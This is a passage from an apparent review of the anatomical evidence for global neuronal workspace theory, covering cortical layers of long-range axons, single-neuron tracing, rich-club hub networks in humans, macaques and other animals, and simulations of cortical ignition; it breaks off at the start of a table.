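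Area 8L, one part of the frontal eye field, best supports the 1998 claim. Between 60% and 75% of its axons to four visual areas, each more than 30 mm away, come from the upper layers. However, the neighbouring part, 8m, sends axons to two of the same areas mostly from the deep layers. Many of the figures for weak pathways are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, as expected if very few cells were marked, so individual percentages are not very reliable. Taken together, they still suggest that both the upper and deep layers supply the long connections of the prefrontal cortex.

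The 1998 paper also attributed the axons that connect the hemispheres to neurons in layers 2 and 3. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* (2025) identifies layer 6 cells as a major source of feedback within and between hemispheres.

Upper and deep cells also differ in how precisely they connect. Markov and colleagues injected two dyes side by side, 2 to 3 mm apart, and mapped the cells each dye marked. For injections into V1, the patches of marked cells were on average 12 times as large in the deep layers as in the upper layers. For V4, they were twice as large. Deep cells were also more likely to contain both dyes, which means that a single cell's axon had branched to both injection sites. This was true of both forward and backward pathways. Upper-layer axons are better suited to carrying detail from one place to another, and deep-layer axons to influencing a wide region, so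 a workspace that broadcasts specific content might need both.

### Layer 5 cells as receivers

In their dendritic integration theory, Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum give the central role to the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. The dendrites around each cell's body receive signals from the senses, while a long apical dendrite rises to layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, where it receives feedback from elsewhere. When signals reach both ends together, the cell fires much more strongly than it would with either input alone. The theory ties consciousness to this coupling between the two ends of the cell, so losing the coupling should end consciousness even if every long axon still works.

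The tracer evidence fits part of this account, since backward axons from distant areas end largely in layer 1, where the apical dendrites are. But the cells that receive this feedback may not be the ones that send signals to other parts of the cortex. Markov and colleagues explain that anatomists generally hold that, in rodents and carnivores, layer 5 cells with a large tuft of dendrites in layer 1 send their axons to structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus. The layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas have slender dendrites that stop short of the surface.

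To see whether monkeys follow this rule, Markov and colleagues used dye to select 46 cells in area V2 that projected to either V1 or V4, then filled them with a stain that showed their full shape. Every upper-layer cell had an apical dendrite with a tuft. So did three of the nine layer 5 cells that projected forward, and a fourth had a dendrite that reached layer 1 without branching much there. The backward-projecting cells of layers 5 and 6 had slender dendrites. Some cells in monkey V2 therefore both receive feedback in layer 1 and send axons to other areas, and most of those in the sample were in the upper layers. The sample is small, comes from young animals and covers a single visual area.

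Dendritic integration theory and the 1998 proposal could each be right about its own part of the loop. Upper-layer cells would carry most forward signals, deep-layer cells would return most long-distance feedback, and tufted cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 would receive that feedback. The two accounts conflict only if a single set of cells has to be the basis of consciousness. In the 2005 GNW model, ignition depends on signals travelling around the whole loop, which gives little reason to think that one set has to be.

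### How many areas one neuron reaches

An injection marks many cells at once, so a map made from injections can't show whether one neuron reaches ten areas or ten neurons reach one area each. To find out, researchers make a small number of neurons fluoresce, image the whole brain at high resolution and follow each axon to its tips.

Single axons can be very long. *A platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of individual neurons* describes five mouse neurons whose axons totaled more than 300 mm in length and together entered 28 brain regions. One layer 5 cell had branches across nearly the full width and height of the brain and along about half its length. The neuron in this small group that came closest to resembling a broadcaster was in layer 5.

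*Mapping the Function of Whole‐Brain Projection at the Single Neuron Level* reports on a set of mouse neurons that project within the cortex and to the striatum, a large structure beneath it. Together the neurons had 20 targets, where a target is any place containing more than 1 mm of a cell's axon. Each neuron reached 4.8 targets on average, 97% reached more than one, and 21% reached at least seven. The 20 targets include the striatum and the fibre tracts, so the average number of cortical areas per neuron must be somewhat lower than 4.8.

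A neuron with about five targets reaches too little of the brain to broadcast alone, but a group of such neurons might. If each neuron reached 4.8 of the 20 targets at random, its chance of missing any given target would be 1 − 4.8/20 = 0.76. The chance that 20 neurons all missed it would be 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4%. A few dozen neurons carrying the same content could therefore broadcast it to every target.

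Real neurons' targets aren't random. Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Single-neuron projectome of mouse prefrontal cortex*, traced 6,357 neurons and sorted them into 64 subtypes by where their axons went. Each of four known networks of cortical areas received axons from its own group of subtypes. *Cellular anatomy of the mouse primary motor cortex* also found distinct patterns, with 13 clusters among 303 neurons. Some clusters contained more cells from particular layers than expected by chance. Adding more cells of one subtype would only reach the same places, so to broadcast, the mouse prefrontal cortex would have to activate several subtypes that together represent the same thing.

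Macaque neurons seem even more specialised. A project led by the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology in Shanghai reconstructed 2,231 neurons from 19 parts of the macaque prefrontal cortex. *Single-neuron projectomes of macaque prefrontal cortex reveal primate-specific connectivity principle* (2025) divides them into 32 subtypes and reports that the subtypes projecting to the parietal lobe differ from those projecting to the temporal lobe. Compared with mouse neurons, the macaque neurons had longer main axons but fewer side branches, and their end branches covered a smaller share of the brain. The paper doesn't give the average number of areas each cell reaches, but these differences suggest more restricted targets.

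Markov and colleagues had found a similar separation in the visual system by injecting one dye into V1 and another into V4. Both areas receive axons from V2, which lies between them. Fewer than 1% of the marked V2 cells contained both dyes, so hardly any sent signals both forward and backward. In areas above V4, where both pathways run backward, the share of cells with both dyes rose with distance from 6% to 30%. The cells that branch to several areas here are in the deep layers, whereas the 1998 paper had placed most workspace neurons in the upper layers.

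Some apparent long connections in monkeys may not be single axons. Yan, Yu and their colleagues compared brain scans with dye tracing for a route between the prefrontal cortex and the back of the brain. The scans showed a continuous bundle, but the tracing suggested that signals cross several synapses on the way. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus* labelled connections of the macaque's lower outer prefrontal cortex and measured the fluorescence in each lobe. About 66% was in the frontal lobe, 18% in the temporal lobe and 5% in the parietal lobe.

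These findings count against the idea that individual neurons broadcast. Populations of neurons can still broadcast, but axon tracing can't show whether the subtypes that project to the parietal and temporal lobes carry the same content.

### Many linked areas, few linked cells

At the level of areas, the macaque cortex is densely connected. The density of a map with *N* areas and *M* one-way links is

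ρ = *M*/(*N*(*N* − 1)),

the number of links that exist divided by the number that could. The macaque map covers 29 areas, so there are 29 × 28 = 812 possible links. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout*, give its density as 0.66, or roughly 536 links. For the mouse they found 719 links among 33 areas, a density of 0.68.

With so many links, nearly every area can reach every other within two steps. If the macaque's links were placed at random, the chance that one area could not reach another, either directly or through one of the remaining 27 areas, would be (1 − 0.66) × (1 − 0.66²)²⁷, less than one in ten million. Real links aren't random, but the calculation shows why two steps are usually enough at this density.

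A density figure gives weak and strong links equal weight, however, and link strength in the macaque varies by five orders of magnitude. Distance explains much of the variation. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, derived a formula now known as the exponential distance rule. If *d* is the length of an axon, the rule is

*p*(*d*) = λe^−λ*d*,

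where *p*(*d*) is the relative frequency of axons of that length and λ sets how fast the numbers fall. In the macaque, λ is about 0.19 per millimetre. The average length is 1/λ, a little over 5 mm, and the share of axons longer than *d* is e^−λ*d*. About 15% should be longer than 10 mm, 2% longer than 20 mm and 0.3% longer than 30 mm.

The mouse has a λ of 0.78 per millimetre, so its axons are much shorter than the macaque's, but its brain is also much smaller. The average distance between two areas is 4.5 mm in the mouse and 26 mm in the macaque. By the rule, 2.9% of mouse axons and 0.7% of macaque axons should be longer than the average for their species. Neighbouring areas in the macaque are always linked, but only about 10% of the most distant pairs are, compared with 50% to 80% of distant pairs in the mouse. *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral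 Cortex* puts the maximum range of axons from one injection at about 10 mm in the mouse, enough to cross its cortex, and 50 mm in the monkey, about half the distance needed to cross its cortex. Larger brains must therefore depend more on relays.

Horvát and colleagues tested how much of the wiring follows from distance alone. They built artificial networks by repeatedly drawing an axon length from the exponential rule, picking a random pair of areas that far apart and adding a link between them, until the network was as dense as the real one. These networks matched the real brains well in the number of one-way and two-way links and in the patterns of connection among three areas, much better than networks in which distance had no effect. Distance can therefore produce much of the wiring without any plan for a workspace.

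But distance doesn't fully expline which areas are linked or how strongly. In *A Predictive Structural Model of the Primate Connectome*, Beul, Barbas and Hilgetag (2017) found that similarity in cell structure is a better predictor than closeness of whether two areas are linked, and that the two together predict this very accurately. Horvát and colleagues found that long links between association areas, which combine information from several systems, are 10 to 100 times stronger than equally long links within the sensory and motor hierarchies. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos give the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex as an example of distant but similar areas with relatively strong connections. This supports the 1998 choice of these areas, since the theory requires strong long-range connections between such areas.

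Tracer injections require a living animal, so nobody has a comparable map for people. Rosen and Halgren estimated from scans and microscope counts that the median number of axons connecting a pair of areas is about 6,200 within a hemisphere and 1,300 between hemispheres. They expect their figures for individual pairs to be within about a factor of ten of the true number.

Their numbers are enough for a rough calculation of how sparse such a link is:

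1. The human cortex has about 11.5 billion pyramidal cells and 360 areas in their atlas, so an average area has about 32 million pyramidal cells.
2. Scans can't show which way an axon runs. Suppose that all 6,200 run from area A to area B. Only about one in 5,000 of A's pyramidal cells then sends an axon to B.
3. With 16.3 billion neurons of all kinds in the cortex, area B has about 45 million. There are 32 million × 45 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, ways to pair a pyramidal cell in A with a neuron in B.
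4. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives 10,000 as the average number of synapses per neuron. Suppose, generously, that each axon makes all 10,000 in B and each on a different cell. That connects 62 million pairs.
5. Dividing 62 million by 1.4 × 10¹⁵ gives about one pair in 23 million.

A map of cortical areas records a link between two areas whether only some of their cells are connected or every cell in one contacts every cell in the other. A brain could therefore have a link between every pair of areas and still leave almost all pairs of distant neurons unconnected. According to Rosen and Halgren, directly connecting all neurons in different areas would take about 10¹¹ times as many axons as the cortex has.

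Even well-known long-range connections contain few axons. Rosen and Halgren estimate that about 58,000 axons join the central parts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which anatomists have long associated with producing and understanding speech. This is fewer than two axons for each word an average university student knows. The bundles between these regions are thick, but only about 1% to 5% of the axons at their midpoint run all the way from one region to the other. The rest join and leave along the way. The connection between the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may have fewer than ten axons per square millimetre of cortex, an area with about 92,000 neurons beneath it. Rosen and Halgren conclude that these two regions probably interact through relays.

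A small number of axons can still have large effects. In the macaque, only about 5% of the synapses in the main input layer of V1 come from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, yet these synapses strongly affect how the layer's cells fire. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos list several features that could make a sparse connection effective, including larger cells, stronger synapses, synapses closer to the cell body, and amplification by local circuits where the axons end.

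A sparse link can still convey specific content. If each of 6,200 axons were either active or silent at a given moment, there would be 2^6,200 possible patterns. But the link couldn't reproduce the separate activity of 32 million cells, so a distant area must receive a much reduced version, which its own neurons must then develop. This reduction suits a workspace with limited capacity, but it also makes broadcast depend heavily on what the receiving areas do.

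### What may be different in humans

In *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, Changeux, Alexandros Goulas and Claus Hilgetag later proposed that human evolution moved the origin of many long connections from the deep layers to the upper ones. If so, tracer studies in monkeys may underestimate the role of layers 2 and 3 in people.

In animals, cortical areas with larger projection cells in the upper layers tend to send more of their connections from those layers. More areas have their largest projection cells in the upper layers in humans than in monkeys, so humans probably have more long connections that begin there. This conclusion is inferred from the size of cell bodies, because nobody has traced the axons in people as anatomists have in monkeys.

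Gene expression provides some further support, since certain projection neurons in layer 3 of the human cortex have gene expression patterns similar to those of deep-layer neurons in mice. This is consistent with similar types of cells having moved upwards, but it doesn't show where their axons go. Brain size alone is an unlikely cause, since whales and elephants have large brains without a marked shift of this kind.

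The same paper reports that areas with poorly differentiated layers send most of their connections from the deep layers, and it describes the association areas at the centre of the primate network as less differentiated than sensory areas. The areas most likely to belong to the workspace may therefore depend less on layers 2 and 3 than visual areas do, which is a difficulty for the original proposal. An upward shift in humans would reduce this difficulty if it affected those association areas, but only a direct count could show whether it does.

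Other features of the human cortex concern how neurons receive signals, not how far their axons reach. The density of spines, the small projections on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, varies little across the cortex in mice and marmosets but a great deal in macaques and humans. In the human prefrontal cortex, neurons deep in layer 3 have a late burst of dendrite growth between about 16 months and two and a half years of age, and the removal of surplus spines continues into the third decade of life. Changeux and colleagues offer a working hypothesis that connects this long development with language and the ability to understand other minds. The timing is at most suggestive, since much else develops over the same years.

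Human brain size probably makes global broadcast harder. Each neuron has roughly as many synapses in a large brain as in a small one, so any two neurons in a larger brain are less likely to connect. This sparseness arguably has advantages, because it keeps local activity patterns separate and lets areas specialise. An upward shift might change which cells carry the long connections, but it wouldn't make those connections plentiful.

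### Which of the 1998 premises hold

At least in monkeys, long axons link distant association areas in both directions, as the workspace proposal assumes. The proposal also appears to be right that prefrontal and parietal cortex have unusually strong long-distance connections. Single-cell tracing suggests that no workspace neuron reaches the whole cortex, but the proposal never required this. A population of cells with different targets could broadcast together.

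The claim about layers needs amending. Upper-layer cells supply most long forward connections, deep-layer cells supply most long backward ones in the visual system, and the prefrontal pathways most relevant to the theory come from both. Later GNW papers improve the claim by adding layer 5, but the tracer evidence supports including layer 6 at least as strongly.

No study has tested the rule that an area contributes to the workspace in proportion to its share of upper-layer pyramidal cells. Beul and colleagues found that an area's cell structure is strongly related to how many connections it has, but that is a different measure. A proper test would compare each area's proportion of upper-layer cells with its number of long axons. Studies also haven't tested whether the human cortex has shifted its long connections towards the upper layers, or the assumption that subtypes with different targets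 carry the same content at the same time.

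## Hub regions as the carrier of broadcast

No single neuron reaches enough of the cortex to broadcast alone, so broadcast must depend on how large groups of neurons in different areas connect. Network scientists study these connections by treating each brain region as a node and each bundle of axons between two regions as a link, ignoring cell types and cortical layers. They then look for hubs, the regions that link most of the others. If a few such hubs exist, they might carry the broadcast, whatever kinds of neuron they contain.

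If hub regions carry broadcast, brain scans of living people can count as evidence, because they can show roughly which regions are linked, though not the layer in which an axon begins. Researchers can also look for hubs in animals that have no layers 2 and 3.

### Degree, path length and participation

A region's degree is the number of links it has. The path length between two regions is the number of links on the shortest route between them. The review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* (Kim and Min, 2020) also describes global efficiency, which is the average of the inverse path length over all pairs of regions. A pair one link apart contributes 1, a pair four links apart contributes ¼, and a pair with no route between them contributes 0.

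High degree isn't enough for a workspace. Brain regions form modules, groups with many links inside them and few between them, and a region could have a great many links that all stay within vision. The participation index measures how widely a region's links spread:

*P* = 1 − Σ (*k*m/*k*)²,

where *k* is the region's degree, *k*m is the number of its links to module *m*, and the sum runs over all modules. A region with 12 links to a single module has an index of 0. If it has three links to each of four modules, the index is 1 − 4 × (3/12)² = 0.75. A region with only four links, one to each module, also scores 0.75, so researchers look at degree and participation together. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, call a hub with an index above 0.5 a connector hub and any other hub a provincial one. Connector hubs are the natural candidates for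 a workspace, since it has to link different kinds of processor.

### How to detect a rich club

Hubs might each serve their own surroundings and have little to do with one another. If they instead have more links among themselves than their degrees would predict, they form a rich club. To test for one, researchers choose a degree *k*, remove every region with *k* links or fewer, and calculate

φ(*k*) = 2*E*>k / (*N*>k(*N*>k − 1)),

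where *N*>k is the number of regions left and *E*>k the number of links among them. The coefficient is the share of possible links that exist. When links have a direction, there are twice as many possible links, so the 2 disappears.

Regions with many links will often link to one another by chance. To allow for this, a computer makes thousands of randomised networks by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their endpoints. Every region keeps its degree but gets new partners. The normalised coefficient is

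φnorm(*k*) = φ(*k*)/⟨φrandom(*k*)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the average over the randomised networks. A value reliably above 1 indicates a rich club.

Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012), in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, illustrate the correction with an artificial network of 48 nodes and 123 links. Its best-connected nodes have 71% of the possible links among themselves, compared with 58% in a randomised version. The difference is real, since only about 4 in 10,000 randomised networks match the original, but degree alone accounts for most of the density. The test can also succeed at several values of *k*, each of which picks out a different set of regions. It can therefore show that a network has a rich club without determining which regions belong to it.

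### What hubs save and what they cost

Linking every pair of 100 areas directly in both directions takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 one-way links. Suppose ten of the areas are hubs. Linking every hub to every other hub takes 10 × 9 = 90 one-way links, and linking each of the other 90 areas to and from one hub takes 180. The total is 270 links, 97% fewer than with direct linking. Any two areas are at most three steps apart, because a signal can go from the sender to its hub, then to the receiver's hub, then to the receiver.

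A single hub serving the other 99 areas would need only 198 links, and a signal between any two of those areas would take two steps. But the hub would be the kind of "cardinal area" that Dehaene and colleagues said the cortex lacks, and losing it would disconnect all the other areas from one another. With ten hubs, losing one cuts off only the nine areas it serves. Van den Heuvel and Sporns suggest that this sort of resilience may explain why the brain's hubs have so many links to one another.

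Using hubs reduces the number of links but increases the traffic on some of them. With 9,900 links, each serves one sender and one receiver. With ten hubs, a link from one hub to another carries signals from any of ten areas to any of ten others, so it serves 100 pairs of sender and receiver. Different contents sent at the same time will compete for that link, and this congestion would limit capacity. Global workspace theory also predicts limited capacity, but in the theory the limit comes from selecting one content and holding back the rest.

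Links between hubs also tend to be long. Harriger and colleagues define a link's communication cost as its length multiplied by the number of shortest paths that use it. In the macaque, the share of total communication cost that comes from links among the 12 most tightly connected hubs is 2.4 times those links' share of all links. An earlier study of people by van den Heuvel, Sporns and others found that about 69% of shortest paths run through the rich club, which accounts for about 40% of the communication cost. *Wiring cost and topological participation of the mouse brain connectome*, which draws on 461 tracer injections, reports that the mouse brain's wiring cost is above the minimum and is especially high for hubs with links to many modules. These costs suggest that the links are useful, but they don't show that their use has to do with consciousness.

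### Rich clubs in people and monkeys

Van den Heuvel and Sporns scanned 21 people with diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of axons by measuring the direction water moves along them. They divided each brain into 82 regions, 68 in the cortex and 14 beneath it, and kept the links that appeared in at least three-quarters of participants.

"Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome" reported a rich club of 12 regions, the same six in each hemisphere. Three of the six are cortical: the precuneus, the superior frontal cortex and the superior parietal cortex. The other three are the thalamus, the hippocampus and the putamen. The cortical hubs were connector hubs, but the thalamus and putamen had most of their links within their own modules. Almost every region had a direct link to at least one of the 12.

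Of the shortest paths between regions outside the rich club, 89% passed through at least one member, compared with an average of 32% for 12 regions chosen at random. Deleting all the links among the rich club's 12 members reduced global efficiency by 18%, whereas deleting links of the same total strength elsewhere reduced it by about 5% at most. But regions chosen at random have fewer links than hubs, so the gap between 89% and 32% combines the effect of having many links with the effect of forming a club.

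Harriger and colleagues separated these effects in the macaque. They used a map of 242 cortical regions and 4,090 one-way links, built from a database of 410 tracer studies. They found 14 rich clubs nested inside one another, ranging from 12 to 45 regions, and examined two of them closely. The innermost has six prefrontal areas, two in or beside the anterior cingulate, two parietal and two temporal. It includes at least one area from each of the five modules they found in the cortex.

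| Shortest paths between outside regions that | Macaque | Randomised networks with the same degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass through one of the 12 innermost regions | 58.4% | 49.9% |
| Use a link between two of them | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Pass through one of a wider set of 34 | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| Use a link between two of those | 41.6% | 28.4% |

Most paths would pass through the hubs even if the hubs did not form a club. But the club greatly increases the use of links between hubs, nearly doubling it for the innermost 12.

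Because tracers show direction, Harriger and colleagues could also compare the paths that enter the rich club with those that leave it. Four frontal areas each receive at least 25% more paths than they send out, and areas in the cingulate, temporal and insular cortex show the reverse. A workspace needs both receiving and sending areas, and routes from the receivers to the senders. The dense links of a rich club can provide those routes.

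The database counts untested links as absent, which is a serious flaw. This map contains only 7% of the possible links, compared with 66% in the 29-area macaque map, which also divides the cortex more coarsely. If the true density is anywhere near 66%, most areas can reach each other within two steps even without hubs. Hubs would then matter more for the strength or coordination of signals than for their reach.

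### Shanahan's connective core

Harriger and colleagues remark that the rich club is "reminiscent" of a workspace. The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan went further and proposed that the global workspace is located in a connective core of this kind. As *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* summarises the hypothesis, regions work in parallel and compete, and the core guides communication among them so that some form a temporary coalition. That coalition determines what the animal does until another replaces it. The hypothesis adds a process of selection, which a map of hubs doesn't show. The core is both the channel through which a coalition spreads its influence and the place where coalitions compete for that channel.

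Shanahan's version can apply to brains without a six-layered cortex. He and colleagues mapped connections in the bird pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, and found a core of hubs surrounded by specialised modules. The largest hub was the nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL. *The conscious crow* argues from this that global workspace theory requires only a network of this shape, not a cortex. If so, a bird could have a workspace even though the 1998 proposal about layers 2 and 3 doesn't cover its brain.

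The core may also change with the task. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* compares people at rest, during the Stroop task, and during a task in which they compare each item with the one two places earlier. Part of the core was the same in all three conditions, and another part was specific to each. Anatomical connections don't change between tasks, so a core that changes must depend on activity as well as wiring.

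### A rich club of activity

In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) looked for the workspace directly in brain activity. They used functional MRI scans, which track activity through changes in blood oxygen, from 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks, including language, gambling, movement and working memory. They reasoned that a global workspace should take part in whatever the brain is doing, so they looked for regions that belonged to the core in all eight conditions.

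To estimate the flow from region *X* to region *Y*, they asked how much the recent past of *X* helps to predict the next value of *Y*, beyond what the past of *Y* already predicts:

*F* = *I*(*Y*next; *X*past | *Y*past) / *I*(*Y*next; *X*past, *Y*past).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The denominator is the information that the pasts of *X* and *Y* together provide about the next value of *Y*. If that is 0.5 bits, and 0.1 of those bits come only from the past of *X*, the flow is 0.2. Each past covers ten scans, or about seven seconds.

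The authors then scored sets of regions. Their formula simplifies to

score = *W* + *R* − *S*,

where *W* is the flow within the set, *R* is what the set receives from the rest of the brain and *S* is what it sends to the rest. Starting with the region that received most, they added others in order until a new member was no longer clearly better than a randomly chosen one. They call the result a functional rich club. Eight regions belonged to it in every condition:

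- the precuneus, posterior cingulate cortex, putamen and nucleus accumbens on the left
- the hippocampus and amygdala on the right
- the isthmus of the cingulate, at its back end, on both sides

Subtracting outgoing flow makes it harder to interpret the result as a workspace. Suppose two sets each have an internal flow of 10 and receive 20 from outside. If the first sends out 5 and the second sends out 20, the first scores 25 and the second scores 10, though the second would be the better broadcaster. The method finds places where information converges, which a workspace needs, but it lowers their score for sending information out, which broadcast requires.

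Deco and colleagues did not study ignition, because functional MRI is too slow to capture it easily. A broadcast lasting a few hundred milliseconds might leave little trace in their measure of outflow. These regions could therefore still broadcast without the method detecting it, but in that case the study provides no evidence that they do.

To test whether the core mattered, the authors modeled 80 brain regions as oscillators, with links taken from diffusion scans. They adjusted the model until its flows had a correlation of 0.6 with those of the resting brain. Removing the ten members of the resting-state club lowered the correlation by 0.28. Removing non-members lowered it by 0.16, even when they were regions with high inflow. Removing four members did no more harm than removing four other regions, but removing five members did more harm than removing five others.

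This is evidence that the club helps produce the pattern of flow in the model. It provides little evidence about conscious access, since the model received no stimulus and the effect of the damage was measured by how much the model's flows differed from those of people at rest.

### Comparison with the regions GNW names

GNW papers have named dorsolateral prefrontal and lower parietal cortex as part of the workspace since 1998, and later papers added other regions. These regions only partly match the hubs found in hub studies.

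| Region | GNW accounts | Human rich club | Macaque, innermost 12 | Functional rich club, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Yes | Partly, within superior frontal cortex | Yes | No |
| Lower parietal cortex | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Yes | No | Yes | No, but in six of eight |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Precuneus | Yes, by 2020 | Yes | No | Left only |
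| Thalamus | In supporting loops | Yes | No | No |
| Hippocampus | As a memory processor | Yes | No | Right only |

The macaque list fits best. The human studies and the recent GNW accounts agree most clearly on the precuneus, and a corresponding area joins the macaque club at the 34-region level. But the 1998 paper did not single out the precuneus, and both human lists omit the lower parietal cortex, which that paper did single out.

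Deco and colleagues think their regions fit the GNW because the regions combine perception, memory, value and attention. In the 1998 proposal, however, memory and evaluation are processors that exchange signals with the workspace. Their list includes the hippocampus, amygdala and nucleus accumbens, so it may mix the workspace with processors it serves. The hubs identified from activity also differ from those identified from anatomy. Deco and colleagues list nine regions in the anatomical rich club of their own data, but only two of these were in the functional club in every condition.

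### How far to trust the hub lists

Even anatomical studies differ on which regions are hubs. *Rich-Club Analysis of Structural Brain Network Alterations in HIV Positive Patients* reports hubs in patients and healthy volunteers that include the putamen, the precuneus and much of the visual cortex, but no frontal region. *Disrupted rich club organization in structural brain networks*, a study of depression and childhood maltreatment, reports that patients and healthy volunteers share a set of mostly frontal and motor hubs, which includes neither the precuneus nor the thalamus. No region is on all three lists when van den Heuvel and Sporns's is included.

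Which regions belong to the rich club also depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. When van den Heuvel and Sporns divided the same 21 participants' cortex into 1,170 pieces, the precuneus and superior frontal cortex stayed in the club, but the superior parietal cortex was no longer over-represented for its size. The most over-represented region, with 3.8 times its expected share, was the cortex around the calcarine fissure. This is where the first visual area lies, and the GNW treats early visual cortex as part of a processor.

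The existence of a rich club is a more stable finding than its membership. Grayson, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Structural and Functional Rich Club Organization of the Brain*, found one with 219 regions, in both children and adults. Its members were in the medial frontal and parietal cortex, the insula and the lower temporal cortex. We can be fairly confident that the human brain has a densely linked core, but much less confident in using a hub list to confirm that the GNW has named the right areas.

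Diffusion imaging also introduces errors. The software traces axon bundles by following the direction of water movement from one small block of tissue to the next, and it can lose a real path or continue along the wrong one where bundles cross inside a block. A large region is also more likely to touch a traced path by accident, but van den Heuvel and Sporns still found a rich club after correcting for region size. Keeping only links that appear in most people removes random errors, but not errors that the same crossing produces in everyone.

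Evidence from other methods answers much of this objection. The macaque evidence comes from tracers, and researchers have also found a rich club in tracer maps of the cat cortex. Kim and Min also describe one in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring biologists reconstructed with an electron microscope. Eleven of its 279 mapped neurons form the rich club. They account for about half of the links between modules, and ten of them help control forward and backward crawling.

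The worm's rich club makes it hard to dismiss rich clubs as an artefact of scanning, but it also weakens the inference from a rich club to a conscious workspace. Power grids also have rich clubs. A dense core could be necessary for a workspace, but anyone who treats it as sufficient has to either accept that the worm has a workspace or explain why it doesn't.

### Finding a route through the hubs

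Most of the numerical evidence for hubs is based on shortest paths. A signal can follow the shortest path only if something directs it at each junction, and a neuron has no information about the layout of the whole brain. Suppose that a signal in the network of 100 areas leaves an ordinary area and takes a random link at every step. Its first step must reach a hub, because the area's only link leads to one. But each hub has 18 outgoing links, so the chance that the next two steps lead to the target area's hub and then to the target area is 1/18 × 1/18, or 1 in 324.

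*A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* reports the same asymmetry in models of brain networks. When signals have little information about routes, hubs are easy to reach but inefficient to send from. They become efficient in both directions only when signals have much more information about the whole network, which takes substantial resources to provide.

De Reus and van den Heuvel (2014), in *Simulated rich club lesioning in brain networks*, found that the importance of links between hubs depends on how signals are assumed to travel. They built a map of 219 cortical regions from scans of 215 people and deleted one link at a time. Deleting a link between hubs hardly changed the average shortest path length, because there was usually another route of the same length. They then measured communicability, which counts every route between two regions and gives shorter ones more weight.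 Deleting a link between hubs reduced communicability by 3.8% on average, compared with 1.6% for a link between a hub and another region and 0.4% for a link between two ordinary regions. When they assumed that signals move at random, the order reversed, and links between ordinary regions mattered most.

In *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks*, Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh (2014) simulated discrete signals travelling through a macaque brain network and found that the rich club carried much of the traffic. The macaque network moved signals faster than networks whose regions had the same degrees, but it lost more of them. They think the brain probably works somewhere between perfect routing and random movement.

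Routing is less of a problem for broadcast than for private messages, because a signal meant for every area needs no address. If each hub in the 100-area network forwards what it receives to all its partners that don't yet have it, a content from one area reaches the other 99 in three steps. The difficulty is then keeping other signals out, because a hub that forwards everything it receives would soon be sending dozens of contents at once.

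### Relaying and broadcasting

A brain hub could carry many separate messages between pairs of regions, as a telephone exchange does between callers, or send one message to all the regions it connects, as a radio station does to its listeners. Its degree, participation, shortest paths and rich-club coefficient would be the same in both cases. Kanai's simulation showed that a dense hub may have only one distinct signal to pass on, whereas an exchange with many separate lines can carry many different signals.

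A hub broadcasts only if it sends the same content to its different targets. Otherwise it is a set of parallel connections that start in the same place. Studying the hub's neurons could show which is the case. Harriger and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the same neurons, with branching axons, link a hub to several other hubs or whether a separate population serves each link.

Grayson and colleagues found that the regions with the strongest correlations in activity at rest also form a rich club, in roughly the same places as the anatomical one. The anatomical club was well integrated across the brain's major networks, but the functional club was highly segregated, with its links mostly staying inside separate systems. This is compatible with the GNW, which doesn't predict that one content will dominate the brain at rest. It also shows that hubs with anatomical links across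 the whole brain can exchange signals more locally much of the time.

Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, point out that the cortex and thalamus have many anatomical hubs, while a conscious percept is unitary. They therefore define the workspace as a functional hub, a role that a population of cells takes on when it binds signals together and spreads the result. On this view, anatomical hubs are well suited to broadcasting, but whether they are broadcasting at a given moment depends on their neurons' activity.

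## Whether long-range wiring makes a causal difference

To find out whether hubs and long axons produce broadcast, researchers have to change the wiring and observe the effects. They can cut or reweight any connection in a simulation, but in people they have to rely on disease, surgery and drugs, which rarely change only one thing. In many of these studies, researchers use ignition, the sudden switch to self-sustaining activity, as a sign that content has entered the workspace.

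### Rewiring a simulated human cortex

Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, simulated a human cortex of 66 regions with 1,148 connections between them, which came from diffusion scans of five men. Every region followed the same equations, so any difference in behaviour between regions had to come from their connections. The input to region *i* was

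*x*i = *wJS*i + *JG* Σ *C*ij*S*j + *I*0,

where *S* is a region's activity, *w* the strength of its connections with itself, *C*ij the weight of the connection from region *j* to region *i*, and *I*0 a constant background current. *J* converts activity into current. The authors varied *G*, which multiplies all the long-range connections at once.

At each value of *G*, some runs of the network started from low activity and others from high. Activity always ended up low below *G* = 0.945 and high above 2.545. Between these values, the network could stay quiet or stay ignited, depending on where it started. Eleven regions ignited at the lower limit and 59 at the upper limit.

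Castro and colleagues then repeated the simulation with altered connectomes.

| Altered connectome | Same links | Same number of links per region | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
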